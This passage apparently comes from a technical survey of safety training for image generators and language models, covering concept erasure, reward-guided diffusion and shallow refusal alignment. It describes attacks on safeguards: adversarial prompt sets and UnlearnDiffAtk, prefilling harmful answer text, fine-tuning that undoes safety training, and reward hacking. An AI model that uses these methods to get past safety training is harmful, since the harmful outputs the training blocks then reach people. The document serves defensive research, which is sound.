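The policy is about level with SAFREE on ordinary prompts and slightly better on adversarial ones. Q16 gave similar results on SD 1.5, at 0.20 and 0.18. The policy raised FID on that model from 14.4 to 15.8, compared with 17.1 for SAFREE. When an attacker switched to an unsafe prompt and altered the latent halfway through sampling, the unsafe share was 0.33 with the policy, 0.68 with SAFREE and 0.72 without protection.

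Without the step-wise rewards, the unsafe shares on SD 1.5 rose to 0.31 and 0.29, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 for the full method in the same experiment. This supports step-wise credit, but removing those rewards also reduced the total weight on safety. A fairer comparison would give the same total safety reward at the end of the chain.

An intermediate score brings errors of its own:

- The endpoint estimate came to resemble the finished image closely only late in sampling. Their CLIP similarity passed 0.9 about 70% of the way through the chain.
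- The probe missed 4% of unsafe states on the original chains and 6% once the policy was steering them. An attack on the whole system raised this to 17%. The probe also inherits whatever its two teachers fail to detect.
- The weight $\lambda(t)$ rises from 0.1 to 1 during sampling because late scores are more reliable. Lowering the unsafe score by 0.5 therefore earns 0.05 at the start and 0.5 at the end, which could teach the policy to wait. With a constant weight and no discounting, the score changes would add up to the total drop, whatever its timing.

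Since the generator itself doesn't change, anyone who has its weights can simply run it without the policy.

### Exploiting a judge without its gradient

For each Stable Diffusion image, a differentiable judge provides a gradient with 16,384 components, one for each number in the latent. A policy gradient uses only one score per image, so it can't follow the judge's gradient towards a pixel pattern that the judge wrongly scores highly. This probably slows some kinds of reward hacking, such as the misleading faces that Shen and colleagues got when they trained the U-Net.

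Policy-gradient training doesn't prevent reward hacking, because it reinforces any mistake that raises the score of some sampled images. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, for example, one version used only unsafe prompts and rewarded images for not matching them. The average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but the model learned to produce degraded images that matched no prompt. FID rose from 91 to 167, whereas the steered reward reached a lower unsafe score, 0.002, with an FID of 99. Policy gradients can also cause mode collapse, the subject of *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024).

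When the reward is differentiable, using its gradient is usually more efficient. Uehara and colleagues describe direct backpropagation as much faster to train than PPO, and the few-step results of Lin and colleagues suggest the same. Neither group compared the two approaches on a safety objective.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* would make a good test case because its reward, a dot product of network outputs, is differentiable. Researchers could train one model on this reward with GRPO and another with a detached gradient such as DRTune, using the same prompts, adapter and compute. They could then use NudeNet and human reviewers to compare the two models at equal reward, on both adversarial and ordinary prompts.

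## Removing a concept: step-by-step and whole-trajectory objectives

Concept erasure usually needs only the name of the unwanted concept, because the original model can supply the training targets, whereas policy-gradient safety training needs a judge to score finished images. Some erasure methods correct one sampling step at a time, while others compute a single loss from the whole sampling chain. One whole-chain method has resisted attacks better than older step-by-step methods, but later experiments suggest that other parts of its training account for much of this advantage.

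### ESD: pushing single steps away from the concept

ESD, a method from 2023 that most later papers use as a baseline, takes two noise predictions from a frozen copy of the original model. One uses the unwanted concept $c$ as its prompt, and the other uses an empty prompt $\varnothing$. Their difference shows which way the concept pulls the image at that step. ESD sets a target on the opposite side,

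$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(x_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}(x_t,\varnothing)\big),$$

and trains the model to minimise $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\|^2$ at a random timestep. If the frozen model predicts 0.5 for "nudity" and 0.2 for the empty prompt, then $\eta=1$ gives a target of −0.1.

Each update runs the sampler up to the chosen step, treats the state there as a constant, and differentiates one network evaluation, so no gradient passes between steps. Kusumba and colleagues argue that choosing timesteps uniformly ignores differences in behavior between early and late steps, which can harm image quality and leave the erasure incomplete.

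### Balancing each step or the whole chain

Their own method, EraseFlow, came out of a comparison between two GFlowNet objectives. Detailed balance constrains each pair of neighbouring states. It needs a learned function $F_t(x_t)$, called the flow, which estimates the total reward reachable from a state. The residual for step $t$ is

$$\delta_t=\log F_t(x_t)+\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)-\log F_{t-1}(x_{t-1})-\log q(x_t\mid x_{t-1}),$$

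and the loss is $\sum_t\delta_t^2$. At the finished image, $F_0$ equals the reward.

Adding up these residuals along a chain cancels all the intermediate flows. If $F_T$ is the constant $Z$, what remains is the trajectory-balance residual from the first section, $\delta=\sum_t\delta_t$. Detailed balance therefore squares the residuals before adding them, and trajectory balance adds them before squaring. The trajectory-balance gradient, derived in the first section, multiplies every step's term by the same factor $2\delta$. In the detailed-balance gradient,

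$$2\sum_t\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c),$$

each step has its own factor.

Suppose three steps have residuals of 3, −1 and −1. Detailed balance makes the first step less probable and the other two more probable. Trajectory balance uses the sum of the residuals, $\delta=1$, so it makes all three less probable. Neither gradient contains a step Jacobian, so the shared $\delta$ is the only link between the steps.

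Kusumba and colleagues tested both objectives on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity as the target. The reward measured how much better an image matched a safe prompt than the unsafe one. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still produced nudity, according to NudeNet. Ring-a-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are collections of adversarial prompts.

| Objective | I2P | Ring-a-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
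| None (original model) | 93.66 | 59.49 | 55.2 |
| Detailed balance | 8.3 | 6.39 | 14.1 |
| Trajectory balance | 2.1 | 2.53 | 1.7 |
| EraseFlow | 2.8 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Most of the evidence comes from MMA-Diffusion, where 1,000 prompts produced 141 failures with detailed balance and 17 with trajectory balance. The other prompt sets are much smaller, and the difference was nine images on I2P (142 prompts) and three on Ring-a-Bell (79 prompts). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of squaring the error at each step rather than once over the whole trajectory, because this version of detailed balance needs a reward for every partly denoised state, and such rewards are noisy. Its training eventually became unstable and the model collapsed.

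### EraseFlow against an adaptive attack

EraseFlow keeps trajectory balance but drops the reward model. It generates a chain with a safe anchor prompt, "fully dressed", then evaluates the recorded steps as if the prompt had been "nudity". Every anchor chain gets the same reward, $\beta$.

UnlearnDiffAtk is a harder test than a fixed prompt list. This attack uses the retrained model's weights to search for prompts that bring the concept back. The table gives its success rate and the resources used for training. FID compares images generated from ordinary captions with real photographs, and the original model's FID is 18.92.

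| Method | Attack success (%) | Training time (minutes) | Peak memory (GB) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 78.81 | 45 | 12.2 | 18.84 |
| DUO | 64.40 | 12 | 27.0 | 18.93 |
| EraseFlow | 33.89 | 2.8 | 42.0 | 17.93 |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.94 | 1,440 | 33.7 | 21.64 |

DUO learns from preferences between images. AdvUnlearn, the most robust method in the table, searches for adversarial prompts during training and applies ESD's per-step loss to them, with a second term that preserves the model's predictions for harmless prompts. Part of its advantage comes from training against the kind of attack used in the test, and it also retrains the text encoder. Still, a per-step loss can leave a model less exposed than ESD does. Combining EraseFlow's U-Net with AdvUnlearn's text encoder and training a little more cut the attack success rate to 1.42%.

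These figures are hard to compare across papers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, used the same attack on the same base model and got 98.3% for DUO instead of 64.40%. Kusumba and colleagues also report results from the best-performing epoch for each task, which may slightly overstate EraseFlow's performance.

EraseFlow uses only 20 steps of a 50-step chain for each update. It always includes the last ten and picks the other ten at random from the first 40, so each of those earlier steps has a one-in-four chance of being included. The loss squares the sum over these 20 steps without rescaling it, so $\delta$ is no longer the residual of the complete chain. Training only on early steps, or on steps chosen uniformly, made the erasure less robust.

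The 42 GB is probably due to holding the activations of 20 steps in memory at once, which the objective doesn't require. Using the figures from earlier sections, rerunning the steps one at a time, as in gradient checkpointing, reduces memory from 200 GB to 10 GB and raises the computation for the 20 steps from 60 units to 80.

### What a constant reward implies

Kusumba and colleagues support EraseFlow with a proposition that the retrained model responds to the target prompt, "nudity", exactly as the original model responded to the safe prompt, "fully dressed", if two conditions hold. The retrained model must have zero loss for the target prompt, and the original must satisfy trajectory balance for the safe prompt. The proposition is valid, but no working image generator can meet these conditions when the reward is constant.

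To see why, hold $x_1$ fixed and vary the finished sample $x_0$. With a constant reward, only two terms of $\delta$ change, $\log p_\theta(x_0\mid x_1,c)$ and $-\log q(x_1\mid x_0)$. If $\delta$ is to stay at zero, the two densities must peak at the same $x_0$. The noising density $q(x_1\mid x_0)$ peaks at $x_0=x_1/\sqrt{\alpha_1}$. The sampler's density peaks at its mean,

$$\frac{x_1}{\sqrt{\alpha_1}}-b_1\,\epsilon_\theta(x_1,1,c),$$

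so the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ must be zero. The terms for this step then cancel to a constant, and the same argument applies to the step before it, all the way back to the starting noise. Because each step adds Gaussian noise, any sequence of states can occur, so the condition has to hold everywhere.

A model with zero loss would therefore always predict zero noise, and its output would be amplified static. GFlowNet theory implies the same result, because a constant reward makes every latent equally desirable. EraseFlow nominally gives chains from other prompts a reward of zero, but the same chain can arise under either prompt, so the reward isn't a well-defined function of the image.

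Replacing the noising terms with the original model's own probabilities would repair the proposition:

$$\delta=\log Z+\sum_t\Big[\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)-\log p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c_{\text{safe}})\Big].$$

This residual is zero for every chain exactly when the two models' steps match and $Z=1$.

### Velocity matching in place of trajectory balance

EraseFlow works in practice because training stops far from zero loss. Each update uses one chain, so the gradient is $2\delta$ times the gradient of that chain's log-probability, where $\delta$ is the shared residual. When $\delta$ is negative, the update makes the anchor chain more probable under the target prompt, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood training. The residual sets only the sign and size of the step, and Adam largely evens out the size.

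Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, reach a similar conclusion for rectified flows, the straight-path flow models described in the first section. In this setting EraseFlow drops the noising terms, leaving

$$\delta=\log Z-\log\beta+\sum_t\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c).$$

On FLUX.1-dev, $\log\beta$ is 25 and $\log Z$ stays near −0.2 throughout training, which keeps $\delta$ negative. Maximum likelihood can therefore replace the squared residual. If each step is a Gaussian with mean $x_t-h_tv_\theta$, maximising its likelihood means minimising

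$$\sum_t\frac{h_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_{\text{safe}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2,$$

where $v_{\text{safe}}=(x_t-x_{t-1})/h_t$ is the velocity the anchor chain actually followed. The whole-trajectory objective has become a separate regression at each step.

They then trained FLUX.1-dev with each version of the loss. The table shows the percentage of unsafe images. The T2I-RiskyPrompts results cover only that benchmark's pornography prompts.

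| Loss | I2P | T2I-RiskyPrompts | Ring-a-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.20 | 51.60 | 63.86 |
| EraseFlow | 9.77 ± 0.79 | 36.66 ± 1.81 | 42.46 ± 3.72 |
| Without $Z$ and $\beta$ | 9.98 | 37.21 | 43.86 |
| Maximum likelihood | 8.92 | 34.93 | 40.00 |
| Velocity matching | 8.49 | 36.32 | 44.91 |

Removing the shared residual made almost no difference. Grebe and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to variation between runs, though on I2P the two simplest losses do slightly better than that variation would explain.

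The sign of the residual matters. When Grebe and colleagues lowered $\beta$ during training until $\log\beta$ fell below $\log Z$, the images degenerated within about ten updates. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kusumba and colleagues found that erasure improved sharply once $\log\beta$ exceeded about 1.6. In the exact theory, $\beta$ shouldn't matter, because the learned $Z$ can absorb it. The threshold makes sense if $\beta$ works in practice by keeping the residual negative.

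This is strong evidence that the trajectory objective doesn't cause EraseFlow's erasure on FLUX. The fall in attack success from 78.81% to 33.89% was measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where nobody has published the same ablation. That ablation would require training with a per-step objective on EraseFlow's anchor chains and 20 timesteps, then running UnlearnDiffAtk.

### Safe anchors and the wording of prompts

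The choice of anchor has a very large effect. Kusumba and colleagues kept EraseFlow's objective fixed and changed only the safe prompt:

| Anchor prompt | Unsafe images on I2P (%) |
|---|---|
| "Fully dressed" | 2.80 |
| "A person in complete clothing" | 7.00 |
| Empty prompt | 9.80 |
| "A person in a long-sleeve business suit" | 29.57 |
| "A red car" | 38.02 |
| "A model wearing lingerie" | 44.30 |
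| "A bowl of fruit" | 51.40 |

On the same benchmark, results differ many times more between the best and worst anchors than between detailed and trajectory balance. Fruit and a business suit are both harmless anchors, but neither works well, so a good anchor apparently has to contradict the unwanted concept directly.

An older method, Concept Ablation, helps separate the effect of anchors from the effect of trajectories. It also uses states from a safe chain and matches the prediction for the target prompt to the prediction for the safe prompt, but only at single timesteps. Grebe and colleagues compared it with the other methods on FLUX.1-dev, using FID to measure drift from the original model's images.

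| Method | Source of states | I2P | T2I-RiskyPrompts | Ring-a-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Unsafe prompt | 17.62 | 46.89 | 62.11 | 14.00 | 4.12 | 32 |
| Concept Ablation | Safe prompt | 12.43 | 32.84 | 47.19 | 19.25 | 8.12 | 35 |
| EraseFlow | Safe prompt | 9.77 | 36.66 | 42.46 | 6.70 | 8.32 | 16 |
| GEM | Unsafe prompt | 6.77 | 19.63 | 28.77 | 1.70 | 8.20 | 3 |

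Concept Ablation achieves most of EraseFlow's improvement on I2P and Ring-a-Bell and does better on T2I-RiskyPrompts, with about the same drift. EraseFlow does clearly better on MMA-Diffusion. The two runs also trained different layers for different lengths of time, so the table can't show how much the anchor samples contribute.

GEM, the method that Grebe and colleagues propose, uses the safe prompt as a target but takes its states from chains generated with the unsafe one. Let $d_{\text{safe}}$ and $d_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the distances from the current velocity to the frozen model's velocities for the two prompts. The loss is

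$$\max\big(0,\;d_{\text{safe}}-\kappa\,d_{\text{unsafe}}\big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the push away from the unsafe velocity. With $\kappa=1$, the loss reaches zero once the velocity is closer to the safe one than to the unsafe one. GEM trains up to the first ten of 28 steps and evaluates them in parallel.

Much of the erasure seems to come from the push. In an ablation on the first five steps, setting $\kappa=0$ gave unsafe rates of 16.33% on I2P and 67.02% on Ring-a-Bell, the latter slightly worse than without training. Setting $\kappa=1$ lowered them to 4.40% and 9.12%, but FID rose from 3.51 to 16.02. Strong erasure therefore doesn't require safe anchor samples, though the safe prompt still supplies half of the training signal.

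Even the wording of the target prompt matters. When Grebe and colleagues replaced "nudity" with "nudity naked erotic sexual", EraseFlow's unsafe rate on T2I-RiskyPrompts fell from 36.66% to 20.42%, close to GEM's result with the shorter prompt, but FID rose from 8.32 to 11.10. A comparison of objectives can easily be misleading if the methods use different prompts or cause different amounts of drift.

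The three adversarial prompt collections in these tests, including one not shown in the table, target Stable Diffusion. Grebe and colleagues leave deliberate attacks on GEM to future work, so GEM's low rates don't yet show the kind of robustness that UnlearnDiffAtk tests.

### TILDE: erasure without a replacement

Anchors force the trainer to decide what should replace the concept. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, avoid this by making images of the concept less probable and leaving the relative probabilities of other images alone. Their target distribution is

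$$p^*(x\mid c)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid c)\,e^{-E(x)},$$

the same form as the reweighted distribution in Adjoint Matching, with $-E$ as the reward. The energy $E$ depends on $s(x)$, the image's CLIP similarity to short descriptions of the concept:

$$E(x)=k\big(e^{10\,(s(x)-\tau)}-1\big)\quad\text{if }s(x)>\tau,\qquad E(x)=0\text{ otherwise.}$$

For fictional characters and celebrities, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.22. With $k=5$, the largest value tested, an image with a similarity of 0.30 has an energy of about 6.1, which reduces its probability relative to images below the threshold by a factor of about 460.

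TILDE trains one transition at a time, using a version of detailed balance that compares gradients instead of log-probabilities. If $\mu$ is the mean of a sampling step, the main condition is

$$\frac{\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\text{pre}}(x_t,t,c)}{\sigma_t^2}=h(x_{t-1},t-1,c),$$

where $h$ combines the energy gradient at the endpoint estimate with a small learned correction. A companion condition differentiates with respect to $x_t$. It needs the Jacobian of a single step but no product of Jacobians across the chain. Each update covers five of the 50 steps.

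Taking gradients made a large difference in a test with the cartoon character Pikachu. TILDE removed the character from 99% of images, while ordinary detailed balance with the same energy removed it from only 40%. Detailed balance may therefore have done badly in Kusumba and colleagues' test because of its form, rather than because it works on one transition at a time.

George and colleagues also measured how much removing a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5 harms its accuracy on other concepts, using a vision-language model as the judge. Each cell gives the percentage of images with the concept removed, followed by accuracy on related concepts and on unrelated ones. The original model's accuracy is 89%.

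| Method | Objects | Characters | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74 / 58 / 79 | 97 / 36 / 77 | 55 / 81 / 84 |
| Concept Ablation | 61 / 91 / 90 | 97 / 59 / 87 | 86 / 72 / 87 |
| DUO | 91 / 76 / 88 | 97 / 46 / 86 | 56 / 49 / 87 |
| EraseFlow | 82 / 53 / 72 | 99 / 16 / 57 | 86 / 52 / 72 |
| TILDE | 97 / 72 / 86 | 99 / 64 / 87 | 88 / 76 / 84 |

EraseFlow's 16% on related characters is a serious weakness that its FID for nudity erasure did not show. Grebe and colleagues found the same problem on FLUX, where the model produced recognisable pictures of three other politicians only 17% of the time after EraseFlow removed Angela Merkel, compared with 75% for GEM. Concept Ablation removes characters almost as reliably as EraseFlow and preserves far more, so the whole-trajectory objective doesn't seem to protect the rest of the model either.

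TILDE takes three to five hours to remove a concept, while EraseFlow takes under three minutes to remove nudity. TILDE's main results cover objects, characters and styles, not nudity or adversarial prompts, so they show better preservation but not greater robustness.

### Which steps to train

Key Step Concept Unlearning (KSCU), by Zhang and colleagues, starts from ESD's loss and trains only the last 70% of the chain. It adds varied prompts and a small term for the empty-prompt prediction. They argue that early steps determine only coarse structure, so training them damages images without removing the concept. The table shows their nudity tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which again measure attack success with UnlearnDiffAtk.

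| Method | Steps trained | Nudity removed (%) | Attack success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | All | 88.2 | 73.7 | 15.4 |
| ESD | First 70% | 90.4 | 57.7 | 69.7 |
| ESD | Last 70% | 85.9 | 80.9 | 15.2 |
| KSCU | All | 96.0 | 54.5 | 18.8 |
| KSCU | First 70% | 91.1 | 59.8 | 15.6 |
| KSCU | Last 70% | 96.5 | 47.2 | 14.1 |
| KSCU | Last 60% | 79.7 | 85.3 | 15.7 |

Training ESD on only the first 70% of steps made its images collapse, as the theory predicts. But training KSCU on the same share did little damage, so training early steps isn't always harmful. For ESD, leaving out the early steps also made the attack more successful. One of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments suggests why. When they used the prompt "naked woman" for only the first five of 50 steps and an empty prompt for the rest, the finished image could still show explicit nudity.

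The order of training may matter as well. Training ESD on the last 70% of steps gave an attack success of 80.9%, compared with 62.7% with KSCU's ordered schedule. The schedule runs through the steps in sequence and gradually moves the start of the window later. With KSCU's published settings, the start moves only two steps in 700 updates, so any benefit probably comes from the sequence rather than the moving window.

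GEM trains only the early part of the chain, almost the opposite of KSCU. The two methods use different models, but their targets may also explain the difference. GEM's safe prompt gives the early steps another complete scene as a target, whereas ESD's loss mainly pushes them away from the unwanted one. If the targets do explain it, early steps would be safer to train when the target specifies what the image should become.

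KSCU also gives some of the most direct evidence on truncation with a safety objective. When training started 40% of the way through the chain instead of 30%, attack success rose from 47.2% to 85.3%. A gradient through only the last four of 25 steps starts even later, 84% of the way through. KSCU trains each step with its own loss instead of backpropagating a final score, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that training only the final steps would leave nudity easy to recover.

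## Language models: which tokens the safety gradient reaches

In an image model, a continuous path connects every sampling step to the finished picture, so a trainer can send gradients back through all the steps or only some. A language model breaks this path by picking a discrete token at each step, and the usual training methods avoid differentiating through that choice. They include every token of a response in the loss, but they often change the model's predictions for the first few tokens far more than for the rest.

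### Why picking a token blocks the gradient

At each position the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. One way to sample is to add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. Suppose "Sure" has a logit of 2.0 and draws noise of 0.3, while "Sorry" has a logit of 1.0 and draws 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model writes "Sure". With the same noise, raising the logit of "Sorry" by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising it by 0.5 changes the output to "Sorry". Because the output only changes in jumps, its derivative with respect to the logits is zero almost everywhere. Holding the noise fixed therefore doesn't give a useful gradient through token sampling, although it does make a diffusion sampler differentiable.

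The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the choice with a blend. If $z$ holds the logits and $n$ the noise, the blend is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big((z+n)/\tau\big),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharp it is. With only the two words above, $\tau=1$ gives 60% "Sure" and 40% "Sorry", and $\tau=0.1$ gives 98% and 2%. The next step receives the same mixture of the two tokens' vectors, so a full-trajectory gradient exists again.

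A high temperature gives smooth gradients but trains the model on mixtures that never occur in use. A low temperature is closer to real sampling, but the gradient is almost zero for most draws and very large for near-ties. DRAKES (2024) uses this relaxation to backpropagate rewards through discrete diffusion models that design DNA and proteins, so its results don't concern safety.

Applying the relaxation to a chatbot would bring back the problems of long chains. A 300-token answer is a chain of 300 steps, which the software must run one after another while recording activations. The judge must also accept blended tokens as input. The standard methods instead treat the text as fixed data, so one pass through the network can train all 300 positions in parallel.

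### How the methods credit early and late tokens

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate refusals written in advance. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Policy gradients train on responses that the model generates itself. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, all three move the parameters along

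$$c\sum_k\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}),$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the text before token $k$. The factor $c$ is the same for every token in the response, much as all steps share one factor in trajectory balance.

| Method | Text it trains on | Credit for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written refusals | $c=1$ |
| DPO | Preferred and rejected responses | $c=\pm\beta\,(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta))$ |
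| Policy gradient | The model's own responses | $c$ is the advantage of the whole response |
| Gumbel-softmax | The model's own blended responses | Derivative of the reward through all later tokens |

In the DPO factor, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\Delta$ measures how far training has separated the two responses. The factor is positive for the preferred response and negative for the rejected one. At the start of training, $\Delta=0$, so the factor is $\pm\beta/2$.

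Supervised fine-tuning does not credit a token for its effect on later tokens. DPO and policy gradients apply one training signal to the whole response, so if an answer turns unsafe at its fortieth token, the first 39 tokens are penalized as much as the fortieth. Gumbel-softmax gives each token its own gradient, but the gradient for early tokens can explode or vanish, as it can over many sampling steps in an image model.

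A shared factor doesn't mean equal gradients. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the update pushes that token's logit in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose a model without safety training would continue a refusal with these probabilities:

| Token | I | cannot | help | with | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Push | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

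The first two tokens supply 84% of the total gradient. The same pattern holds when DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response. Once a harmful answer has begun and its next tokens are nearly certain, the loss pushes their probability down only weakly.

### Shallow alignment

Safety alignment is called "shallow" when it changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and found the pattern in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained models began at least 96% of their responses with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

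Those openings can prevent most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. Such a version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but the rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its responses start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Gemma-7B's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal once it has started, so safety training can produce good scores by teaching only the opening.

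To see how deep the change goes, they compared the aligned model with its base model, the version before safety training, one token at a time. Take a harmful instruction $x$ and a fixed harmful answer $h$. At position $k$ both models receive the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and the measure is the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

$$D_k=\sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})},$$

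where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. In a simplified example with just two possible continuations, refusing and answering, the numbers might be:

| Position | Aligned model (refuse / answer) | Base model (refuse / answer) | $D_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.007 |

At position 1, for example, the aligned model behaves very differently from the base model. At position 20, both models are continuing from 19 tokens of a harmful answer, and safety training makes almost no difference to what comes next. The measured curves also showed much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. When an evaluator supplied the start of a harmful answer, the aligned models continued with harmful content in a growing share of responses as the supplied text got longer, from near zero to over 50%.

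Part of the cause is that people rarely write training examples that begin to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so it rarely receives a penalty for what it would do after one.

Despite this weakness, the model's internal state contains information about harm later in a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. It found that the network's internal state at this marker distinguished harmful from harmless responses increasingly well as the response went on, and much more clearly than its state at ordinary tokens. The next-token predictions make little use of this information.

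### Why the late gradients are small

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn the arithmetic of the refusal example into a theorem. They define autoregressive consistency as the tendency of a language model to carry on in the direction its text has already taken. Formally, after some position $t_c$ the base model gives every next token of a training response a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. If the logits change with the parameters at a rate of at most $C$, the late predictions satisfy

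$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big\|<C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

The late terms in the supervised and DPO gradients are then also small. An update barely changes the late predictions, so they stay confident, and the next update barely changes them either. After many updates, the aligned model therefore differs from its base model mainly in the first $t_c$ tokens.

In language models, the safety gradient fades at the late tokens even though the loss covers the whole response and the software computes every term. In the image methods, the early steps receive no gradient because the trainer chooses to truncate it.

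The assumption of near-certainty is too strong for real text. Lyu and colleagues checked it on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions. But they argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, and they call the result a soft version of the assumption. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the bound is $C$, which holds for any probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 also gets a push of 0.5, and a long refusal contains hundreds of tokens.

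The argument would hold under a different assumption, that the base model already continues refusals in about the same way as the training data. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over text sampled from that model, which is also why policy gradients can subtract a baseline. The gradients from late tokens would therefore largely cancel over many examples, even if the model is not certain of any single token.

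The theorem has two other limits. Its cap on the learning rate tightens as the number of updates grows, so the theorem applies only while the parameters stay fairly close to their initial values. It also assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens, and proves only that the late ones stay put.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, which reverses safety training, and measured a much larger gradient at the first few tokens than at later ones. Six updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

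### Training the model to recover

If late gradients are small because the model is already confident, training needs late positions where the model is confidently wrong. Qi and colleagues built examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. The refusal is very unlikely at that point, so its first tokens get a large gradient. Training on these examples increased the KL divergence at later positions and made several kinds of attack less successful.

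Lyu and colleagues argue that extra depth isn't enough, because a response can also go wrong after a long stretch of refusal. Their method tries inserting a short unsafe passage at each of 32 random points in a refusal. It picks the point where the current model most strongly prefers continuing the harm to refusing, and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. Half of the loss comes from ordinary instructions, to preserve general ability.

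They compared three ways of further training Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs, when the evaluator supplies 50 tokens of unsafe text.

| Training | Unsafe text at the start | Unsafe text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Recovery from the start | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 points | 11.0 | 3.4 |

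Each kind of recovery training did best on the test that most resembled it, so the model learns to recover mainly in the situations it practised. With Gemma-2-9B, training on the worst points again helped greatly inside a refusal (2.1% against 17.0%) but did worse at the start (18.1% against 13.5%).

The training also helped against attacks it hadn't included. An attack that optimises the wording of the prompt succeeded 34.5% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 2.5% after training. That comparison left out the other two kinds of training, so it doesn't show that the choice of insertion point caused the drop.

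The gradient probably remains concentrated in this method too, because once the model has written the first few words of the recovered refusal, it can again continue by itself. The training moves the point of high gradient around the response instead of spreading the gradient evenly.

### A different account of the fading signal

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, had already blamed weak gradients at late tokens, but they explained the weakness differently. They argue that late tokens depend on more context, which dilutes their gradient, and that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

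The first of these reasons is doubtful. In a transformer, the loss at position 200 backpropagates through the same number of layers as the loss at position 2, so the gradient path is no deeper for late positions. The second effect is real, because attention carries gradient from late losses back to the internal states at early positions. But all positions share the same parameters, so this alone doesn't explain why the early predictions change more. The confidence explanation is simpler, and it also predicts that the gradient should stay strong at late positions where the model assigns low probability to the training token.

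Bach and colleagues' measurements agree with those of Qi and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. They also counted "base-favored tokens", which the base model considers more likely than the aligned model does. On harmful prompts, the count fell from about 45 in the first positions to 35 from position 15 onwards, and most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. They treat these tokens as a sign of unfinished learning. But any two models that differ will have some, because each model's probabilities add up to one. The count also falls along the response just as the KL divergence does, so it may simply be another measure of how far apart the models are.

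Bach and colleagues found stronger evidence by lowering the logits of these tokens at every position, in proportion to the gap between the two models. When an evaluator supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most general benchmarks. The small late differences between the models therefore contain useful safety information, and amplifying them is enough to stop this attack almost completely. However, this method requires running both models for every token. A training version penalises the same tokens and teaches the model to imitate an exaggerated form of the aligned model. It cut attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

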